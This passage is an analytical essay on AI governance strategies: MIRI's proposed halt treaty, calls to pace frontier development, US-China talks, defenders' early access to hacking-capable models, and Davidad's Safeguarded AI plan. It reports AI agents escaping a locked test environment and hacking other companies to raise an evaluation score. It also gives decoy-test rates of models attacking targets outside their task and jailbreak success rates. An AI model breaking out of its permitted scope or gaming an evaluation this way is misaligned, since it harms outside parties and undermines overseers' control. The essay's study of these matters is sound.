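MIRI, which originated the idea of a pivotal act, also turned to governments. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large AI training runs, track every GPU sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 MIRI announced in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that it would put more effort into policy and public communication. It thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time and wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood the problem far better.

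This follows closely from Yudkowsky's earlier position. If nobody can build a powerful and aligned AI in time, nobody can perform a pivotal act, but somebody still has to stop the other developers. MIRI therefore kept the aim of stopping them but gave up on using AI to do it. Yudkowsky had written in *AGI Ruin* that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the disaster, and his *Time* essay therefore calls for a halt that applies to everyone, including governments and armies.

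MIRI's draft treaty, first published in 2025, would set up a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit how much computing power anybody may use to train an AI, and inspectors would track chips and check what their owners do with them. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the most intrusive part, but the rest would fail without it, because better algorithms would let developers train increasingly capable AI within any limit on computing power.

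Hendrycks and colleagues argue against moratoriums. They say that armies want the very abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, that without means of verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and that states will break their promises unless they are threatened with force. These are good objections to a voluntary pause, but MIRI's proposal includes inspectors, and Yudkowsky has been blunter about force than almost anyone. On this point the two plans are much closer than their reputations suggest, since both ultimately depend on the possibility that somebody will destroy a data centre. MIRI wants the parties to agree on the rule first, while Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual vulnerability already provides most of the restraint, without long negotiations.

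A bigger weakness of MIRI's plan is that the political will for it does not exist, as MIRI concedes in the draft treaty. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly once leaders believe the danger is real, and that a draft should be ready when it does. That is plausible, but the plan then depends on something frightening enough to convince governments and mild enough that they can still respond.

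### Pacing the frontier

Something of that kind happened on a small scale in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score in a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training. He later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

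A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it. Simon Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. The signatories urge Washington to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

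That headline goes further than the letter. As Nolan describes it, the signatories want the government to help build the means of slowing down in case this ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down that summer, and a signatory could keep working at full speed for years. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces. The company believes that "at some point in the future" AI may speed up the development of new models so much that the world will need to pace it.

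Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, defends asking for the tools first. Pacing will require cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, and if nobody prepares for it, he writes, the world will either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means. Those means would presumably include missile strikes on data centres. He seems right that the tools have to come first. In the previous section's two-developer example, each developer raced because neither could check on the other, and a company that slows down alone loses business without making its rivals any safer. But governments also need a way to decide when to use the tools. Without one, a government could spend several years improving chip tracking and never conclude that the time had come to slow down.

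Amodei moved in the same direction during the year, publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan 2026) summarises its main proposal. Independent assessors would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the state could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. This would give the plan real force, but only over companies within the state's jurisdiction. Because the power applies to what reaches the market, it might not cover a model that a company used only in its own laboratory to design the next one.

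On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what others did, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. The companies promised this first because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its competitors. Evaluators alone do not slow development, though. Coordinating the pace would, but each company needs the others to do it, and might also need its government's permission because such an agreement resembles a cartel.

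Amodei's original worry about rivals remains. Days before the July letter, according to Willison, Anthropic published its position on open-weights models, which anybody can download and run. In it, Amodei warned again that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than American ones, and he called for a crackdown on "distillation", the practice of training a model on a competitor's outputs. One objection to pacing is that China would catch up while American companies waited. Amodei's answer seems to be to keep chips and models away from China while seeking an agreement with it. These aims are not contradictory, since arms control has worked between rivals before. But the agreement would require China to accept a limit that locks in its disadvantage, and a country that is behind has more to gain by refusing.

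### What Washington and Beijing did next

On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI". President Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is not evidence that the talks are about machines far smarter than people.

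On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced new export rules. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese firms cannot use the chips through data centres there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

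Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. He also said people should be careful about the technology's negative sides. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives his account alongside one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which mentions human control of AI but, in the passage quoted, nothing specific about armies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they are expected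 to meet again in Miami in December.

None of these steps limits how many projects may build dangerous AI or how fast. Shared testing practices could lower p a little, if the companies use them. The incident channel could lower h, because a quick warning helps the other side contain a rogue system. It might also prevent a misunderstanding that matters for deterrence. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies without anyone ordering them to. If something similar happened to a Chinese data centre, China might reasonably think it was the second or third rung of the sabotage ladder. A telephone call explaining what had happened would help, if China believed it.

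The chip rule resembles the entente's plan to deny adversaries hardware, but it lacks the plan's incentives for other countries to join. Amodei's coalition would want to attract countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia with a share of the benefits, whereas the rule makes them apply for a licence. According to HeadTopics, Trump has also suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer chips will have overtaken them. Such a policy would aim for a lead of a few years. Amodei thinks a temporary lead could be enough, but only if the coalition has decided what terms to offer while it lasts.

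### How much of the pivotal act remains

| | Entente | Deterrence by sabotage | MIRI's halt | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A coalition of democracies | Each major power | A coalition led by the United States and China | Companies first, then governments |
| What force stands behind it? | Military superiority | Hacking, then missiles | Inspections, and attacks on violators in the last resort | National law, if legislators pass one |
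| What does AI do? | Provides the weapons and the prosperity | Little, apart from inspections | Nothing essential | Little; automated AI research is what the plan would slow |
| What changes? | N, if the terms forbid rival projects | N for as long as deterrence holds, and p if projects hurry less | N | p, and perhaps N later |

The entente is the closest to a pivotal act. One alliance would use powerful AI to change the strategic situation so much that its opponents had no real choice but to accept its terms. Many countries would join willingly, and if it went well, the process would take years and destroy nothing. But the adversaries would be agreeing because they faced a stronger army, and Critch had already objected to bargaining with competitors under the threat of "or else" as a kind of force. The pivotal act was also meant to end the acute risk period, but the entente would do so only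 if its terms restrained the several companies inside the coalition, which would still be racing each other.

A single act of sabotage under the deterrence plan closely resembles what Critch objected to in 2022. It is unilateral, the target does not consent, and hacking into a competitor's computers was the first item on his list. But it stops one project only for a while, and rivals can do the same to the attacker. It is not pivotal by Arbital's test, because it delays the outcome without changing which decisive outcomes remain possible. It could become part of something pivotal if the powers use the time to agree on the supervised project that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

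MIRI's halt would count as a pivotal outcome if it lasted, and Critch's term "pivotal process" fits it well, because many states would each enforce a part of it. The halt would be a treaty for the countries that signed it, but for a country that refused and had its data centres bombed, a coalition of states would differ from a single laboratory with nanomachines mainly in having warned it first. The warning matters because it gives the country a chance to comply. Yudkowsky had raised the question of violence with Critch in 2022, and in *Time* he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

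The employees who called for pacing asked for a way to slow AI development without saying who should use it, so their calls are not a pivotal act by anyone. If governments build such a system, however, a state could use the same chip tracking and inspections to stop only its rivals.

Critch warned in 2022 that a laboratory's plan to shut down its competitors would frighten them into racing harder. Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to hold competitors back. Both can be right, because the effect of a threat depends on whether the developer can hide. A developer with a huge data centre visible to satellites has good reason to stop when a rival threatens to destroy it, while one that can train a dangerous model on a few thousand scattered chips has good reason to hurry and keep quiet. As algorithms improve, more developers will be able to hide, and threats will become less useful,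 including those made by states.

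## Giving defenders early access to models that can hack

Fixing a software flaw keeps out everyone who relied on it, including attackers nobody knows about, whereas a state can threaten a data centre only if it knows where the data centre is. Buterin's case for d/acc relied on giving defenders early access until software became easier to protect than to attack. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried this on a large scale. Each had built a model that could break into well-protected software and gave only selected defenders access to its full abilities.

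A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its owners did not intend, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is code that fixes it. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's developers don't know about. Much of the world's software is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code, and the maintainers who look after it are often volunteers.

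### Fifty partners, then two hundred

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps including some that would be careless with them.

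Eleven other organisations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

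Anthropic then looked for ways to let more defenders benefit without handing over the model. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. In August it therefore put Mythos 5, the successor, inside a scanning tool for business customers. Customers submit code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit. A person must approve every patch. On 6 October Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for three levels of more direct access.

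### Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working exploits without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at this level. In one expert-led test, Astra built a series of exploits that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself.

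Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model soon but keep its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations.

Other defenders apply through a programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier offers OpenAI's general models with looser restrictions for defensive work, and its Red tier offers models specially trained for hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions, which include identity checks, monitoring, limits on permitted uses and legal attestations. On a set of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for users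 with Daybreak Blue access, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%.

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and community banks have priority. By then 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval. On 5 November OpenAI released a more specialised model to Daybreak Red customers. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as a system for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes.

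### How long the lead lasts

If attackers and defenders received such a model on the same day, both would start searching the same programs for flaws. Defenders would be at a disadvantage because they have to repair every flaw an attacker might find, and an attacker needs only one. A head start lets defenders repair some flaws first, but any that remain when attackers catch up are at least as dangerous as before, because they are now easy to find. How much early access helps therefore depends on how long the lead lasts and how quickly people can finish repairs.

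In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated the lead by comparing models anybody can download with models that companies keep on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the models on 70 short tasks, from exercises for technical novices to problems for experts, and in simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

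On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched company models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI concluded that the two models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it had tested through most of 2025.

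Suppose the lead begins on the day defenders get the model. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. Users are therefore protected about 59 days after the maintainer receives a report of the flaw. If the report arrives on day 1, they are protected well before a four-month lead ends. If it waits 100 days for somebody to check it, they are protected on day 159, which is more than five weeks after a four-month lead ends but seven weeks before a seven-month lead ends. With a four-month lead, a report has to reach the maintainer within about two months to be of use.

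The 4–7 month estimate may not apply to Mythos Preview, because AISI says it does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in ability. If it did apply, the lead, counted from April, would have ended between early August and early November. But The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested a newer open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, it was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, though ahead of GLM-5.2. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

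There are also reasons to think the lead is shorter. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its comparison covers only models that the public can obtain, so it would leave out a good model that an intelligence service had built or stolen.

### Repairs fall behind

Early results were impressive where organisations could repair their own code. Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Businesses using a publicly available Anthropic model to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

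Work on open-source software has gone much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, records the company's totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published totals for 2 November. OpenAI runs a similar effort with the security firm Trail of Bits and reports the results in *Daybreak*.

| Open-source effort | Flaws | Repaired | Share |
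|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | 1,596 reported | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, 2 November | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI and Trail of Bits | 858 identified | 143 patches accepted | 17% |

Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers repaired about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 unrepaired flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. By November, Anthropic had also collected nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, most of which nobody outside the company had checked. These figures somewhat overstate the backlog, because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them, and some reports will turn out to be wrong or unimportant. However, a flaw counts as repaired once the maintainer releases a patch, even if nobody has installed it, so some users may still be exposed to flaws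 that are counted as repaired.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the figures around the end of the summer for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. He found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 repaired flaws, but its detailed list had only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. He also noted that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one as a vulnerability.

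However, most findings that people have checked were genuine. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they reviewed for Anthropic. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a report by two European Union cyber agencies on 27 software projects, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. But many of the flaws are less serious than the model rated them, which does harm because maintainers use the ratings to decide what to repair first.

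Defenders have too few people to fix flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites a study in which 94% of widely used open-source projects relied on fewer than ten developers for more than 90% of the code they added in a year. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security organisations concluded that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm defenders in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

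Both companies have since shifted money and tools towards fixing vulnerabilities. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two products that OpenAI introduced in November. In one, AI agents trace a flaw through the code and prepare a patch for engineers to review. In the other, agents attack the patched program to check that the exploit no longer works.

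There is some sign that this helps. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. CyberScoop reported that owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI announced with the model, while TechCrunch described the 948 as potential issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches. If CyberScoop is right, the backlog in the table may be temporary.

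The same announcement included at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, about six months after Mozilla had fixed the 271. Some may be in code that Mozilla has added since, and OpenAI's model may also find flaws that Anthropic's could not. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage, which requires that programs eventually run out of serious flaws or that developers catch new ones before release. If each stronger model keeps finding flaws that earlier ones missed, defenders will have to search and repair everything again with every generation, with only a few months to finish each time.

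### Who chooses the defenders

Buterin wanted defensive technology to spread power, but in this trial Anthropic and OpenAI have decided who may use it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Later that month OpenAI wrote that such capabilities should not be concentrated "in the hands of a few", but in September it would not say which organisations were testing Astra. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in who gets access, since Fortune reports that it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

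Governments also affect who gets access. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in collaboration with the US government, which at one point issued an export-control directive suspending all access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to business customers by late August, but the suspension showed that defenders in other countries can lose access because of a US government decision.

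In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind. This would partly answer the objection, because a competitor's bank or a hospital in an unfriendly country could at least appeal to someone other than the seller. In October security teams were still applying to Anthropic itself for access.

Access matters less for software that everybody shares. When a partner repairs Linux, every hospital that installs the update benefits, whether or not it is a partner itself. A water utility with old software written only for its own equipment gets nothing from that repair and needs its own search for flaws. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. It had about 200 partners in June, and OpenAI's programme had 2,000 approved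 organisations and workspaces in September.

Giving more people access lets attackers use the model too, though, so two aims of d/acc, early access for defenders and dispersed power, conflict here. A company can give defenders a lead only by refusing the model to everyone it has not approved. Anthropic's scanning tool partly resolves the conflict because many customers can use it without controlling the model. But the list of flaws it produces is also useful to attackers. Anthropic intends customers to scan only code they own, but anyone can copy open-source code and submit it.

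Defenders' head start also depends on a careful company being ahead. Anthropic drew this conclusion in April, when it called the new hacking abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. If the most careful developer pauses for two months while the makers of open models continue, the next group of defenders gets about two months less of a head start. A slowdown like the one AI employees and executives called for would avoid this only if it also applied to the developers who are behind.

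### The same skill in the wrong hands

A defender who wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous often has to write the exploit, and an attacker would ask for the same code. The companies can judge a request only by its wording and the customer's history and identity documents, so strict limits also block legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders often got refusals from all the leading models. According to TechCrunch, some security researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. AISI's tests support part of this complaint. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again. A long attack run with it cost about $1.19, compared with about $85 for the Anthropic models it resembled.

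Generous access also has risks. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, and the model refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick independently had an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI has safeguards beyond the model's refusals, including automatic monitors that look for misuse across several conversations, so the chance of completing an attack should be lower.

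None of this deals with an AI that attacks without being asked. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test in which they were meant to attack only practice targets. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards it uses for customers would have prevented the incident. But a laboratory may run a model without those safeguards to measure how well it can hack, long before any defender receives it, and restricting the list of customers gives no protection at that stage.

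Afterwards OpenAI rebuilt the situation with decoy systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without safeguards, and Astra never did. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports a similar test of the November model. Without explicit safety instructions, that model attacked targets outside its task in 0.07% of cases, compared with 49.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With such instructions, the November model never did.

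These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests around a failure it already knew about. GPT-6 Cyber's training also included a simulation of the July incident, so good results on similar tests are weaker evidence of how it would behave in situations nobody has thought of. At a rate of 0.07%, if defenders ran a million tasks as tempting as those in the test, the model would attack somebody else's systems about 700 times, although most real tasks would presumably be less tempting.

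### What early access changes

The company that owns the model first chooses who receives it, though governments can overrule the choice. Protection then depends on repairs by thousands of engineers and maintainers. No single actor has to perform a heroic feat, and if a few partners do nothing, the other repairs are still useful.

Companies consent to early access by applying for it, and they need no one else's permission to repair their own software. Maintainers have less choice, because they receive large numbers of reports whether or not they have time for them. Nobody asked the owners of older, unrepaired systems whether AI companies should build models that can break into those systems.

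Early access is meant to lower h in the toy formula, since a rogue AI that finds fewer ways into other computers is easier to contain. Training models to hack may also raise p by making a loss of control more likely. If repairs lower h from 50% to 40% while p rises from 5% to 6.25%, the yearly risk stays at about 22%. Nobody has measured either change. The argument for the companies is that models are becoming good at hacking anyway, because the skill comes from general ability at writing code. If so, early access lowers h without raising p much.

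The AI has to find flaws, judge how serious they are, write patches and stay within the limits its users set. People have to trust it with their source code, and they have to trust the company with a list of thousands of unpatched flaws. Anthropic publishes only cryptographic hashes of these, which let outsiders confirm later what it had found without learning the details now. A thief who obtained the list would get the results of the defenders' search without needing a strong model.

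A developer who refuses to cooperate loses only access to the tools. They can still train any AI they like, but it will have a harder time breaking into software whose owners have already installed the patches.

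## Evidence that words were changed for the sake of reputation

Repairing Firefox is so different from melting the world's GPUs that early access is clearly not the old plan under a new name. Other proposals are harder to judge, because their supporters want nearly what Yudkowsky wanted but describe it in milder terms. They may have found a better way to achieve it, or they may only have learned to avoid words that frighten people.

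### Signs of a merely verbal change

The evidence would suggest that only the words had changed if the same people continued the same plan under a new name, if someone admitted that the old term had become a liability, or if funders kept paying for exactly the same work. It would suggest otherwise if the new idea had a separate origin, or if the people who adopted it started doing something different. Bostrom's differential technological development dates from 2002 and Ord's existential security from 2020, so neither philosopher coined his term to disguise the argument that broke out around 2022, though someone could still have borrowed either term for that purpose.

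These signs can mislead, because people who keep working under a new name may have changed their minds about what the work is for. Early research also tends to look the same whatever its purpose. For example, a mathematician who finds a way to prove that a program is safe may be helping to build a system for policing the world's computers or one for running a power station.

If a company never uses the old term, "pivotal act," in public, that is only very weak evidence that it has no plan to shut down its rivals. Suppose that one AI company in ten secretly has such a plan, and that 95% of those companies never say "pivotal act" in public, compared with 99% of the rest. Learning that a company never uses the phrase would then lower the probability that it has the plan from 10% to about 9.6%. These numbers are invented, but realistic ones would give a similar result, because few people outside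 a handful of forums use the phrase.

Choosing a milder word is also different from denying a plan. Someone who drops the phrase "pivotal act" but describes everything he intends to do misleads nobody. If he describes only the pleasant parts, he leaves out what his rivals most need to know, and if he tells them he will never interfere with their projects while he prepares to do so, he is lying. Blunt language can leave things out too. Yudkowsky's readers learn from "burn all GPUs" how much power he thinks an act would need, but not which act he would choose.

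### Davidad's plan in 2022 and 2023

The clearest before-and-after case is David Dalrymple, a researcher who publishes as Davidad. Davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), asked how to build an AI that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than those that already exist. His answer had five steps:

1. AI services help people write a formal model of the world, based on existing science, that experts can read and check.
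2. Other services help the representatives of various groups, whom he calls stakeholders, to express in the same formal language what must not happen.
3. Developers train a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, inside the model. A checking program then tries to prove a limit on how likely the policy is to cause the forbidden outcomes.
4. A bargaining procedure chooses among the policies that pass, and the stakeholders decide, perhaps by weighted vote, whether to use the chosen one.
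5. The policy acts in the real world for a limited time and hands detailed tasks to narrower systems.

The world model is a set of models, because nobody knows which one is right, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Suppose a policy would cause a disaster with a probability of 0.1% in one model, 0.2% in another and 2.1% in a third. The average is 0.8%, but a limit of 1% still rules the policy out because the worst case exceeds it.

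Davidad was open about the purpose. He told a questioner that he would prefer AIs that people could trust as moral agents, but feared that plans to build them would not succeed before somebody built AGI. So he also wanted "an anti-AGI defensive TAI" (transformative AI), and a footnote mentions an initial period in which the system builds "planetary-scale infrastructure". *Gearing up for long timelines in a hard world*, from July 2023, treats his proposal as an example of a pivotal act.

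*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Davidad proofread, explains the plan for a wider audience and uses Critch's term, "pivotal process". Its examples of processes that the stakeholders might choose are "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot", which are hardly milder than Yudkowsky's. The term fits how the decision would be made, since many countries and companies would take part. It fits the execution less well, because one top-level policy would direct the work, and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* warns against relying on a single AI system. Kolly and Segerie say the architecture functions more like an international organisation than a single agent, which is true of its committees and its many narrow systems.

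However, the plan depended on agreement from the start. In *AI Neorealism* (2022), Davidad wrote that he was optimistic about negotiating the adoption of strategies that clearly improve on the alternatives, and thought that other strategies would need unrealistic political victories. His first post on the architecture speaks of a strong improvement for "an implementation-adequate coalition", meaning enough parties to carry out the plan. He wanted consent before he had government money or a new name for the plan, so he did not add it later to make the plan respectable, though a coalition large enough to act can still leave others out.

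### The same plan as Safeguarded AI?

Davidad later became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. In March 2024 he added a note to his 2022 post saying that his ARIA programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, had made the post largely outdated. He no longer used "OAA", short for open agency architecture, as a proper name, but still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture. He gave no reason for the new name.

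In *A list of core AI safety problems*, first published in August 2023, he calls the plan "Safeguarded AI (formerly known as an Open Agency Architecture, or OAA)". He evidently updated the introduction, since his answer to the first problem is still labelled "OAA Solution". There he proposes that people specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of trying to specify everything they value, which he says would "buy humanity some time".

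His comments on the forum LessWrong give some idea of how his thinking developed. They are undated, but in one he hopes to fund an experiment by the end of 2025, which suggests he wrote it while at ARIA.

| | Posts of 2022 and 2023 | Later name and forum comments |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A formal world model, a specification and a proof | Still an open agency architecture, by his own account |
| Aim | End the acute risk period | Great economic benefits from narrow uses; he still notes when a task falls short of ending the period |
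| Typical task | Planetary-scale infrastructure against AGI | Robots that install solar panels without harming animals |
| Who agrees? | A coalition whose members bargain and vote | People who settle the specification and safety limits for each use |

By the first test this looks like a renamed plan, since Davidad is pursuing the same method. But the tasks he describes have become much smaller. A robot that installs solar panels does not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Davidad acknowledges this, calling such tasks valuable "even if they fall short of ending the acute risk period". He also thinks AI could transform economic growth without the public getting direct access to the most general systems.

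Davidad may have moved to smaller tasks because they are easier to specify and prove safe, because a national agency can pay for them without an international coalition, or because they are easier to defend in public. His comments support the first explanation. He was answering the worry that a system with strict safety requirements would do nothing, and he offered the robots as an example of ambitious work that people could specify without paralysing the system. He doesn't mention the other two reasons there. He also mentioned the larger aim on a public forum under his own name, which someone trying to conceal it would be unlikely to do, although this doesn't show how the programme's backers describe it to ministers.

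ARIA's spending does not settle whether the words were changed for the sake of reputation either. In a later review, one of the two explainers, Kolly or Segerie, put the funding at $74 million over four years and reported that ARIA had hired a large team of mathematicians to work on the theory behind the world model. The 2023 roadmap already included that work, so what people were doing had not changed here. But the theory would be equally useful for a system that ends the acute risk period and for one that controls a factory.

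Outsiders would learn more from a prototype. The 2023 roadmap proposed a toy version of the system based on the video game Super Mario, and the reviewer regretted that nobody had built one after two years. A commenter who had studied the underlying mathematics for six months could not guess what the toy version would be. Someone later added that ARIA had issued a funding call to test the approach in a video game.

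The same reviewer still thought this was the only plan that could lead to an AI capable of "a true pivotal act", and valued it because it could be done more ethically and democratically than other acts of that kind, but doubted that it would be ready in time. The old vocabulary therefore survived among the plan's supporters after the programme was renamed, so any attempt to remove it was ineffective. In 2025, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* still listed a problem about "pivotal processes", taken from Davidad's 2023 list.

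### A plan that should not feel like a slowdown

The best evidence that Davidad thought about presentation is in the appendix to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, much of which he wrote. According to the appendix, decision-makers will find it "more palatable" to join a coalition that develops safer AI if they hear a good story about how the coalition will govern the result to everyone's benefit. Advocates could defend limits on AI in terms of fairness and the public good as well as safety.

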